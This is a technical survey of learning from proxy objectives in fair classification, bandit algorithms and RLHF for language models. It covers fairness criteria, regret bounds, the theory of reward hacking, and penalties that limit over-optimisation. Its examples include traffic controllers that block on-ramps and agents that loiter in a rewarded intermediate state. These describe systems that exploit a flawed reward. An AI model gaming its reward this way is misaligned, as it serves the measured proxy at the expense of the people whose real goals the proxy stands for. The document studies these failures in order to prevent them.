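# Learning from proxy objectives in fair classification and bandit algorithms when the proxy differs from the human goal

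## Goals, proxies and the two learning problems

A proxy objective is a recorded quantity that a learning system optimises because the data doesn't include what people actually want. For example, a hospital may use patients' bills to find the sickest, a court may use arrest records to predict who will commit another crime, and a video site may use clicks to measure viewers' satisfaction. This problem takes different forms in two branches of machine learning. Fair classification studies programs that sort people into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", under rules that limit how differently the program may treat groups such as men and women. Bandit algorithms learn by repeatedly picking an option and observing how it turned out. Researchers in both fields have proved strong guarantees, but most of them apply to the proxy rather than the goal.

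### Goal, proxy and the premise between them

The goal, written Y*, is the outcome that people care about. Y* is usually absent from the data, so a system learns to predict a proxy, written Y, which is an outcome that the data do record. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same notation and gives typical pairs of goal and proxy: medical need and the cost of care, recidivism and re-arrest, creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and a supervisor's review. For a system that acts and collects rewards, the goal is r*, the reward that people care about, and the proxy is r, the numerical reward that the system receives.

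Training on Y and then trusting the result for Y* assumes that doing well on the proxy means doing well on the goal. This is the alignment assumption. For a classifier, it means that a rule with few errors against Y also has few errors against Y*. For a system that chooses actions, it means that the actions with the highest average r also have the highest average r*. The crudest version is Y = Y*, and Guerdan and colleagues find that five published methods for combining human judgement with a model's predictions tacitly assume it.

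The usual check on a model, comparing its predictions with the labels in held-out data, cannot expose a failure of this premise because those labels are also Y. High accuracy shows only that the model predicts Y. Guerdan and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence, including a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues named the Oracle Test. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considering what worries would remain. Better prediction cannot remove those worries, which often concern the difference between Y and Y*.

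### Classification by minimising error

A classifier is a rule h that takes the information on file about a person, the features X, and returns 1 or 0. It learns from past cases, each with the person's features, protected group G (such as race or sex) and a label Y. In the loan example in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), the features include income, payment history and the size of the loan, the group is race, and the label records whether the borrower defaulted. Below, Y = 1 means the good outcome, which for a loan is repayment.

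The quantity to minimise is the error,

err(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y),

the share of people for whom the rule and the label disagree. Nobody can compute it for the whole population. The learner therefore takes a family of candidate rules, such as decision trees, and picks the one with the lowest average error on the past cases, a method that textbooks call empirical risk minimisation. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the standard guarantee. With N candidate rules and n independent cases, the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most an amount of order √(log N / n), so four times the data halves the bound. Y* appears nowhere in this guarantee.

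### Three ways to compare groups

A classifier with a low average error can still treat one group much worse than another. Removing group membership from the features is not enough to prevent this, because other features often reveal it. A postcode, for example, may be a good predictor of race. Researchers have therefore defined criteria that compare the classifier's decisions across groups, three of which appear often in the literature.

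Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

P(h(X) = 1 | G = A) = P(h(X) = 1 | G = B).

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat two earlier objections to demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the rate of the outcome differs between groups. Suppose 60 of 100 college applicants in one group would graduate, and 30 of 100 in another. A perfect rule admits 60 and 30, which violates demographic parity. Admitting 45 from each group satisfies it, but turns away at least 15 future graduates in the first group and admits at least 15 people in the second who will not graduate.

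Hardt and his co-authors proposed two criteria that a perfect classifier always meets. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people with a good outcome have the same chance of a positive decision in either group:

P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

For a loan, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. It doesn't constrain decisions about people who would default. Equalized odds adds the same equation with Y = 0, which makes the false positive rates equal too.

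Hardt and colleagues use Y for the true outcome and assume that the training data contain it. An auditor with real files usually has only the recorded label, and so compares people whose recorded label is 1. Measured discrimination is the gap between groups computed from the recorded data, and true discrimination is the same gap computed from the true outcomes and the true groups.

### From criterion to constraint

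To build a criterion into training, Agarwal and colleagues turn it into inequalities that the classifier must satisfy while it minimises error. For demographic parity the problem reads:

minimise err(h), subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | G = a) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ c for every group a.

The constraint requires exact equality when the slack c is zero and permits a small gap when c is small and positive. In practice, it also includes some allowance for sampling error, since the rates are estimated from a finite dataset. Equalized odds has the same form but compares the rates separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. Equal opportunity uses only the comparison among people with Y = 1.

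Their algorithm gives each inequality a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and alternates between two steps. The first raises the weight of any constraint that the current rule violates, and the second converts the weights into penalties for individual cases and fits a new rule to those penalties. If group B has too few approvals, the penalty for refusing its members rises, and the next rule tends to approve more of them. The algorithm stops when neither step could improve its own objective by more than a preset tolerance, and it returns a random mixture of the rules fitted along the way. The refitting needs no special learner. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes the version in the Python library Fairlearn, where the underlying learner needs only functions for fitting and predicting.

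Hardt and colleagues instead leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its decisions afterwards, for example by setting a different score threshold for each group. Both approaches estimate the rates from the available data, so, as Blum and Stangl (2019) point out in *Recovering from Biased Data*, a learner that has only biased data to train on also checks the fairness criterion on biased data.

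### Bandits

Classification starts from a set of past cases with known outcomes. Many systems have no such data and must collect it while they operate. Researchers have studied this situation since the 1930s as the bandit problem, a name that comes from slot machines. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists ad placement, website optimisation and packet routing among its modern uses.

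In a bandit problem, the learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and observes a reward for that action only. In the contextual version, the learner first sees information about the case, the context x, and can choose an action based on it. For example, *Fairness in Learning*, by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, describes a lender who learns how applications relate to repayment by repeatedly granting loans and observing the results.

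Regret is the standard measure of success. Write r*(x, a) for the average goal reward of action a in context x. Then

Regret(T) = the sum over rounds t of (max over a of r*(xₜ, a)) − r*(xₜ, aₜ),

where aₜ is the action that the learner picked. Each round adds the difference between the best available action and the chosen one. With r in place of r*, the same sum gives the proxy regret, and this is what the standard theorems bound, because r is all that the learner receives. Regret without a qualifier means the loss in r*. Under the alignment assumption, a learner that masters r has mastered r* as well.

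A greedy learner, which always picks the action with the best average so far, can get stuck on the worse action. Foster and Rakhlin show this with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3/4. The learner tries each once. One time in four, the better action gives 0 on that trial, and the learner never tries it again. From then on, it gets 1/4 less reward per round on average than the better action would give, a loss of about 250 over a thousand rounds.

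The remedy is exploration, which means trying an action to learn about it even when it does not look best. A learner can explore at random in a small share of rounds, but using confidence bounds loses less reward. For each action, the learner adds to the average reward so far a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√m, where m is the number of times it has tried the action. It then picks the action with the highest total, called the upper confidence bound. An action can have the highest bound because its reward is high, in which case picking it loses little, or because the learner has hardly tried it and the margin is still wide. In the second case, another trial narrows the margin, so the learner cannot keep picking a much worse action for long.

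Regret grows at most like T^(2/3) with random exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions. With upper confidence bounds, it grows at most like √(KT), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Joseph and colleagues note that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(KT) without assumptions about the particular problem.

A learner can be improving even while its total regret grows, as long as its regret per round falls. If regret equals √T, the total after 100 rounds is 10, or 0.1 per round. After 10,000 rounds the total is 100, or 0.01 per round, and after a million rounds it is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. The average decision gets closer to the best one. If regret is proportional to T, regret per round stays the same however long the learner runs, so the greedy learner in the example does no better on average after a million rounds than after ten.

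Contexts make the standard harder to meet, because the learner is now compared with the best action for each case. A learner that never gets the same applicant twice has to generalise from similar ones, so it fits a function that predicts reward from context and action. The usual theorems assume that the true average reward function belongs to the family of functions the learner can fit.

### Who produces the data

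Unlike a classifier, which is given its data, a bandit algorithm determines what data it gets through its own choices. A doctor, for example, sees how patients respond to the treatments she prescribes but learns nothing directly about those she withholds. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the greedy learner's failure to this missing information. They explain that if every round revealed the rewards of all the actions, the greedy rule would be ordinary error minimisation and would work well.

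A wrong proxy can be harder to correct in a bandit problem than in a fixed dataset. An analyst who distrusts the labels in a fixed dataset can go back to a sample of cases and look for the true outcomes. Once a bandit stops taking an action, it produces no new cases of that action to check. If a misleading reward caused it to stop, its later data contain nothing that would correct the mistake.

The two problems are harder to separate in practice than in theory, since most datasets used for classification result from earlier decisions. Courts, for instance, observe re-arrest only among defendants whom a judge released. Guerdan and colleagues treat this problem, known as selective labels, separately from errors in the label itself.

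### A lender with two groups

A small example with round figures can quantify these differences. It applies Blum and Stangl's labelling-bias model to a lender. Y* is whether an applicant would actually repay, and Y is the outcome in the lender's records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the group that the best rule approves | 50% | 50% |
| Cases in which the best rule's decision matches the true outcome | 80% | 80% |
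| Good outcomes that the records turn into bad ones | none | 40% |
| Bad outcomes that the records turn into good ones | none | none |

The best rule is the one that makes the fewest errors against Y* of any rule based on the features. It may use different features, or weigh them differently, in the two groups. Its mistakes fall at random, at a rate of 20% among both the people it approves and the people it refuses, and no one could have predicted them from the features. The corruption is random too. Each good outcome in group B has a 40% chance of being recorded as a bad one, whatever else is true of the applicant. For example, a clerk might too readily record late payers from group B as defaulters, although they later pay in full.

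The example assumes that the file contains an outcome for every applicant, although a real lender would lack outcomes for the people it refused. It also assumes that the groups truly repay at the same rate, so any difference between their recorded rates comes from the recording or from chance. Blum and Stangl rule out chance by assuming unlimited data. They concede that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that arrest rates for certain crimes differ widely between groups that commit them about equally often.

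### Where a mismatch can enter

The lender's records go wrong at the label. Goal and proxy can also come apart elsewhere:

- Label: the recorded outcome differs from the true one, often more for one group than another (label bias).
- Group variable: nobody recorded the protected group, and an analyst guesses it from a name or an address.
- Feedback: the reward that a bandit receives runs systematically too high or too low (biased feedback).
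- Model form: the true reward function lies outside the family that the learner can fit.
- Timing: an early signal, such as the first instalment on a loan, stands in for an outcome years away.
- Human choice: the system infers what people want from what they do, and people do not always act on what they want.

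## How closely a proxy must match the goal

A proxy rarely matches its goal exactly. The mismatch can be harmless or ruinous, depending on the kind of agreement between the two and how hard the system optimises the proxy.

Suppose a system chooses one option x from a set. The options can be a bandit's actions, candidate rules for classifying people, or whole plans of behaviour. Option x has value f(x) under the goal and g(x) under the proxy, and higher is better for both. For a bandit in a given context, f(x) is the average of r* for action x, and g(x) is the average of r. Let x* be the option with the highest f and z the option with the highest g. A system that optimises the proxy perfectly picks z, so it loses f(x*) − f(z) in value under the goal.

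### Grades of agreement

| Agreement | Exact condition | Loss from picking z |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | g(x) = f(x) for every x | none |
| Same ordering | f(x) > f(y) exactly when g(x) > g(y) | none |
| Uniform closeness | g(x) lies within ε of f(x) for every x | at most 2ε |
| Correlation | f(x) and g(x) correlate positively when x follows ordinary behaviour | no limit |

A proxy can lead to the right choices without equaling the goal. A college with 50 places admits the right people as long as it ranks its applicants correctly, even if its estimate of each applicant's chance of graduating is ten points too low.

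However, the proxy must match the goal's ordering of the options the system chooses between. For example, a treatment might have a poor, moderate or good result, worth 0, 0.6 and 1 under the goal and 0, 0.2 and 1 under the proxy. Both put the three results in the same order. Under the goal, a treatment that always has a moderate result is worth 0.6, more than the average of 0.5 for a treatment that has a good result half the time and a poor one the other half. Under the proxy, the two treatments are worth 0.2 and 0.5, so it ranks the gamble higher. To rank every gamble correctly, a proxy g must have the form g = a·f + c, where f is the goal, a and c are constants, and a is positive.

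The limit for uniform closeness takes one line to prove:

f(z) ≥ g(z) − ε ≥ g(x*) − ε ≥ f(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because f and g are close, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher g than z. A bandit can lose up to 2ε per round, so its regret can grow in proportion to T even if it learns r perfectly. A learner that has to fit a linear model to such rewards can lose more.

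The same argument covers classifiers. In the earlier lending example, group B makes up 30% of applicants, half of group B would repay, and 40% of those repayments are recorded as defaults, so 6% of all labels are wrong. Correcting these labels changes any rule's error rate by at most 6 percentage points. The rule with the fewest recorded errors therefore has a true error rate at most 12 points above that of the best available rule. This limit applies to all applicants together, so if the extra errors all fell on group B, they could affect up to 40% of its members.

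Correlation is the weakest kind of agreement between a proxy and the goal, and the easiest to check. It depends on how often each option occurs in ordinary behaviour, so an option that almost never occurs barely affects it, even though an optimiser may pick that option.

### Why overestimates do the harm

Uniform closeness treats errors in both directions alike, although they have very different effects. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a sharper bound that separates them:

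f(x*) − f(z) ≤ inf over x of [f(x*) − g(x)] + sup over x of [g(x) − f(x)].

To prove it, add and subtract g(z):

f(x*) − f(z) = [f(x*) − g(z)] + [g(z) − f(z)].

Since z has the highest g, the first bracket equals the infimum. The second bracket is the proxy's overestimate of z, which cannot exceed its largest overestimate of any option. The bound is exact when z is the most overestimated option.

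The infimum is small if at least one option has a high proxy value. The supremum is small only if the proxy overestimates no option by much, which is far harder to ensure. Take three options with goal values f = (1.0, 0.9, 0.2) and proxy values g = (0.95, 0.9, 1.1). The proxy is within 0.05 of the goal on the first two options, but maximizing it selects the third, for a loss of 0.8. The infimum is 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1 and the supremum is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their sum, the bound, is also 0.8. Uniform closeness, with ε = 0.9, gives a looser bound of 2ε = 1.8.

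An underestimate of the same size does much less damage. If g = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the proxy underestimates the best option by 0.9, so the system chooses the second option and loses 0.1. Underestimating the third option by 0.9 would cause no loss, because the system shouldn't choose it anyway. Overestimating every option by the same amount is also harmless, because the infimum falls by as much as the supremum rises.

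The more options there are, the more likely the proxy is to overestimate at least one. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the proxy values it correctly, while each of the others is worth 0 but has a 1% chance of a proxy value of 1.5. A system that picks the option with the highest proxy value will choose a bad one about 10% of the time if there are 10 bad options, 63% if there are 100 and 99% if there are 500. Buckman and colleagues expect most practical problems to look like this, with a few good policies, a huge number of bad ones and too little data to assess them all.

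They study a system that must choose a policy (a rule for acting) using a fixed set of past data. Their remedy, pessimism, subtracts from each policy's estimated value a margin for how uncertain the estimate is. At full strength, this removes the supremum from their bound but counts the uncertainty twice in the infimum. The data then need to cover only one good policy well, instead of all policies.

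Upper confidence bound algorithms add a margin for uncertainty to their estimates, whereas pessimistic algorithms subtract one, because a bandit can correct an overestimate by trying the option. But if the bandit's feedback is the proxy, more trials bring its estimate closer to the proxy g(x) without reducing the difference between g(x) and the goal f(x). Pessimism has the same weakness, because its margin depends on how little data there is and not on that difference. For example, a hospital with millions of accurate bills has almost no uncertainty about costs but can still be wrong about who is ill.

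### How the strength of optimisation matters

Few systems jump straight to z. Training usually starts from some base behaviour and shifts it gradually towards options with a high proxy value. A standard way to model this is to let p₀(x) be the probability of option x at the start and set

p_b(x) = p₀(x) · exp(b·g(x)) / Z_b,

where Z_b makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number b measures the strength of optimisation. At b = 0 the system behaves as it did before training, and as b grows it concentrates on the option with the highest g.

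To see what happens to the goal, differentiate with respect to b. Each probability changes at the rate

p_b(x) · (g(x) − E_b[g]),

where E_b is the average under the current policy, so options with an above-average proxy value gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by f(x) and summing over the options gives

d/db E_b[f] = E_b[f·g] − E_b[f]·E_b[g] = Cov_b(f, g).

The true reward therefore rises while the goal and proxy covary positively under the current policy, and falls once their covariance is negative. The initial covariance determines only the effect of the first small step. The same calculation for the proxy gives the variance of g, which is never negative. The proxy's average therefore keeps rising, and someone who tracks only that average won't notice when the true reward starts to fall.

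For example, suppose three options have base probabilities (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), goal values (0, 1, −5) and proxy values (0, 1, 2). The proxy values equal the goal values for the two common options, but the rare option has the highest proxy value and the lowest goal value.

| b | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Average proxy | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
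| 1 | 25% | 71% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 10% | 78% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1% | 47% | 52% | 1.51 | −2.1 |

The covariance starts at +0.17 because early training mostly moves probability from the first option to the second. It reaches zero near b = 0.77, where the true reward peaks at 0.52. Beyond that point, probability shifts mainly to the third option, and by b = 4 the system performs far worse than it did before training. A trial at a low b would have shown a real improvement.

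### Goals with attributes left out

In that example the harmful option was there from the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive a similar rise and fall from scarcity, in a model where the proxy contains no mistake about anything it measures. It simply leaves something out. Their argument has these premises:

- People care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
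- Resources are limited. A constraint that tightens with every attribute determines which states are feasible, and each attribute has a floor.
- The proxy rises with each attribute that it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.
- The system pushes the proxy as close to its highest feasible value as it can, and it has no other concern.

If the system settles in a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

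That outcome would do no harm if attributes traded one for one, both in the resources they use and in what people gain from them, because the losses and gains would cancel. The main theorem assumes a further condition that excludes this case: for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every attribute it omits and every u, fully optimising the proxy ends with utility of at most u when that attribute's floor is low enough. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. For instance, it holds if the benefit of each attribute per unit of resource falls towards zero as the attribute grows, along with some regularity conditions.

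Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the floors are zero, the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) with a utility of 16, and the proxy is the sum of the first two attributes. Shifting resources towards those two initially raises utility, which peaks at 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). The proxy is then 10 and can still rise to 14.1, at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is also 14.1, lower than at the start. Floors of zero keep the damage modest, which is why the theorem's more dramatic conclusion requires lower floors.

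The paper's result depends largely on the premise that the system optimises the proxy completely, and both of the paper's remedies weaken that premise. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. It then cannot trade those attributes away, so with a suitable proxy any gain on the proxy is also a gain for the human goal. This requires control over attributes that nobody may have listed. The second remedy is to replace the proxy regularly. At each step people include the attributes that matter most to them at the margin, and they intervene before the trade-offs turn bad. This guarantee also requires that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. If the system may waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee.

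### Proxies that can never mislead

Replacing a proxy in time takes supervision. A safer proxy would be one that can never improve while the true reward gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies such that one function is strictly higher for the first policy and the other is strictly higher for the second. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally even when their true rewards differ.

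Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to every room is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

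These successes depend on the robot having only eight policies. The central theorem covers sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning that some policy's probabilities can all be adjusted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. On such a set, if neither of two reward functions is indifferent between all the policies, they either rank the policies identically or rank at least one pair in opposite orders, which makes them hackable. The paper's abstract states the result more loosely, saying that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which omits the case of identical rankings.

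A bandit policy assigns a probability to each action, and its average reward is the sum of the actions' rewards weighted by those probabilities. The policies with equal average reward under f therefore lie on parallel lines or planes, and so do those with equal average reward under g. If the lines or planes for f cross those for g, some small change to the policy raises one average and lowers the other. This is avoided only if the two sets are parallel and both averages rise in the same direction, which for a bandit means g = a·f + c with a positive.

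For instance, let f = (1.0, 0.9, 0.2) again and let g = (1, 1, 0), a coarse rating that only separates good options from bad. The pair is unhackable if policies must always take the same action. But a policy that takes the first action 95% of the time and the third 5% of the time is better than always taking the second action under f (0.96 versus 0.90) and worse under g (0.95 versus 1.00). Bandits that explore at random use mixtures of this kind. Skalse and colleagues also show that it does not help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, since both sets still contain open sets.

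The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that an unhackable proxy that is neither indifferent between the policies nor equivalent to the goal exists whenever at least two policies differ in how often they visit each state and action. This fails for a set of exactly two policies if the goal prefers one of them, because a proxy that is not indifferent must either agree with the goal or reverse it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line.

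Hackability is too strict a test of whether a proxy is dangerous. The coarse rating above is hackable, yet the actions it rates highest are worth 1.0 and 0.9, so fully optimising it loses at most 0.1. The definition makes no distinction between trivial and disastrous reversals, and it includes reversals between policies that no training process would reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

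### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a weaker test that compares the optimised system with a base policy, such as the way people already drive. They find the condition of Skalse and colleagues too strict, but describe it as requiring the proxy to be a multiple of the true reward. The theorem also allows adding a constant to every reward, since that preserves the ranking. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. It is hackable if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

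One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But when the autonomous cars are trained on speed alone, they block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

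Correlation guarantees nothing about full optimisation, but it does give a guarantee for policies that stay close to the base. Let ρ be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

goal gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For a single choice, it is the sum of p(x)²/p₀(x) over the options, minus 1, where p(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities that the new and base policies choose option x. The bound requires that the base policy sometimes chooses every option the new policy might choose.

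When both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals ρ times the goal, where ρ is their correlation, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the goal and has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. Any proxy gain above that amount must come from the goal.

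In the three-option example, ρ is 0.43. At b = 1 the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.05, and the actual gain is 0.06. At b = 2 the bound allows a loss of up to 0.32, and the actual loss is 0.25. A correlation below one half was therefore enough for the bound to certify the safe step but not the harmful one.

The certificate depends on measurements of the goal in a sample of ordinary behaviour, which can miss rare events. A sample of 100 choices from the base policy has a 37% chance of missing the third option. Goal and proxy would then agree on every observed case, the estimated correlation would be 1, and no caution would be needed according to the formula.

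Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for divergence from the base policy. They tested it in several simulations, including traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where closer to zero is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | True reward |
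|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three cases. In traffic and insulin dosing, it recovered most of what training on the true reward could achieve, but in the pandemic simulation it recovered little. These results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer without access to the true reward could not choose that strength as reliably.

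The divergence here compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action. A penalty based only on differences in the choice of actions can miss the danger when effects accumulate. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to very different glucose levels over time. In a contextual bandit, one choice does not affect the next case, so that penalty is equivalent to a penalty on the full divergence.

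*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold. It proves that, under its assumptions, optimising the corrected reward does no worse than a reference policy.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

A small error in the reward can also do great damage when its effects accumulate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines proxies that reward progress towards a goal as if the progress were valuable in itself. People design rewards this way to speed up learning.

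The example has three states. In a common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a final state with a large reward M. From there it returns to the common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, completing the cycle earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever earns 5 per step. The optimal agent for the proxy therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

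The proxy's error is 6, small compared with the reward of 100. The uniform closeness guarantee still holds, but it only limits the loss to 12 per step, which is useless when the best policy earns less than 1 per step. The error does damage because the agent can rarely return to the valuable state but can stay in the intermediate one all the time.

Learning from human preferences can also produce such rewards. A common method is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and fit a reward that explains their preferences. If people favour a clip because it ends in a promising position, the fitted reward can include the value of that position. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each comparison covers a single step and the comparisons link all the states, the method, given unlimited data, learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward. In their example, optimising this learned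 reward again produces the worst average for all but small values of M. They leave a general theorem for more complex environments to future work, and expect their exact definition of the error to be too restrictive for real environments.

### Language models as bandits

Training a language model on human preferences is often a single-choice problem of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Answering one prompt is a contextual bandit problem in which the prompt is the context, the answer is the action, and the reward model's score is the proxy. Conversations over several turns and tasks that use tools are not bandit problems, because earlier actions affect later ones.

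Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score g(x) when the new model p moves away from the base model p₀. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) under the new model. The policy that maximises the score minus this penalty is p₀(x) · exp(g(x)/λ), rescaled to add up to 1. This is the policy from the three-option example with b = 1/λ, so a weaker penalty means harder optimisation.

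The KL penalty grows slowly when a model starts to favour answers that it used to give very rarely. In the three-option example, it rises about fifteenfold between b = 1 and b = 4, from 0.13 to 1.98, while the chi-squared divergence rises about 94-fold. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend chi-squared for language models too. In their test, a smaller reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training on the proxy alone reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These results are strong evidence that some penalty is necessary, but only weak evidence that chi-squared is better, because the KL runs varied by 0.27, more than the difference between the two penalties.

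*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) extends the covariance calculation from a small step to all of training. For a given prompt, the total change in true reward equals the covariance, under the base model, between the true reward and exp(g/λ) divided by its average. Anyone with true ratings for a sample of the base model's answers could therefore estimate this change before training. In the paper's tests, which used the reward model's own scores, about a thousand answers per prompt were typically enough. The estimates converged more slowly when the penalty was weak, because a few rare, high-scoring answers then dominate the average.

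The same paper bounds the loss from using a proxy by a constant times the product of the true reward's standard deviation and the proxy's root-mean-square error, both under the base model. The constant depends on λ, and the exact expression for the loss contains the proxy's error divided by λ in an exponent. An error with little effect under a strong penalty can therefore have a large effect under a weak one.

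Averaging several reward models reduces this error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models, the result approaches that of the true reward at a rate of 1/√n. They assume that the models are right on average, so that their errors cancel. If every model learned from raters who prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the errors would not cancel, and adding models would not help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

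They also compared training methods by how much reward each one gained for a given KL divergence. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the theoretical limit on both a summarisation and a safety task. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. But the reward here is the proxy score that the methods optimise, and a higher score does not necessarily mean a better result on the goal. In the three-option example, the best of 4 samples has a KL divergence of 0.46, an average proxy of 0.98 and an average goal of 0.71. The theoretically optimal policy at b = 2 has almost the same divergence (0.47) and a slightly higher average proxy (1.01), but its average goal is only 0.20.

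Best-of-N also leaves the language model unchanged. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sees this as a reason to apply preferences after training when they may change or conflict, because training on one fixed reward makes the model less adaptable and can amplify the reward's errors. A developer who discovers that the scorer is wrong can replace it without retraining the language model. But selecting among answers is still optimisation, and with the faulty proxy from the example, the average goal value falls to 0.43 for the best of 10 samples and to −2.8 for the best of 100.

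### How much a safe proxy has to contain

If limited optimisation is safe and full optimisation is not, one response is to improve the proxy until even a highly capable system can optimise it fully. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower limit on the information about the goal that such a proxy would need. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that doing something uninformed would have met. The required number of bits is at least

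(1/p) · KL(V, v).

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. V is the safety threshold, v is slightly above the value expected from optimising a reward unrelated to the goal, and KL(V, v) is the divergence between two coin tosses that land heads with probabilities V and v. The factor 1/p appears because nobody knows beforehand which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe ones.

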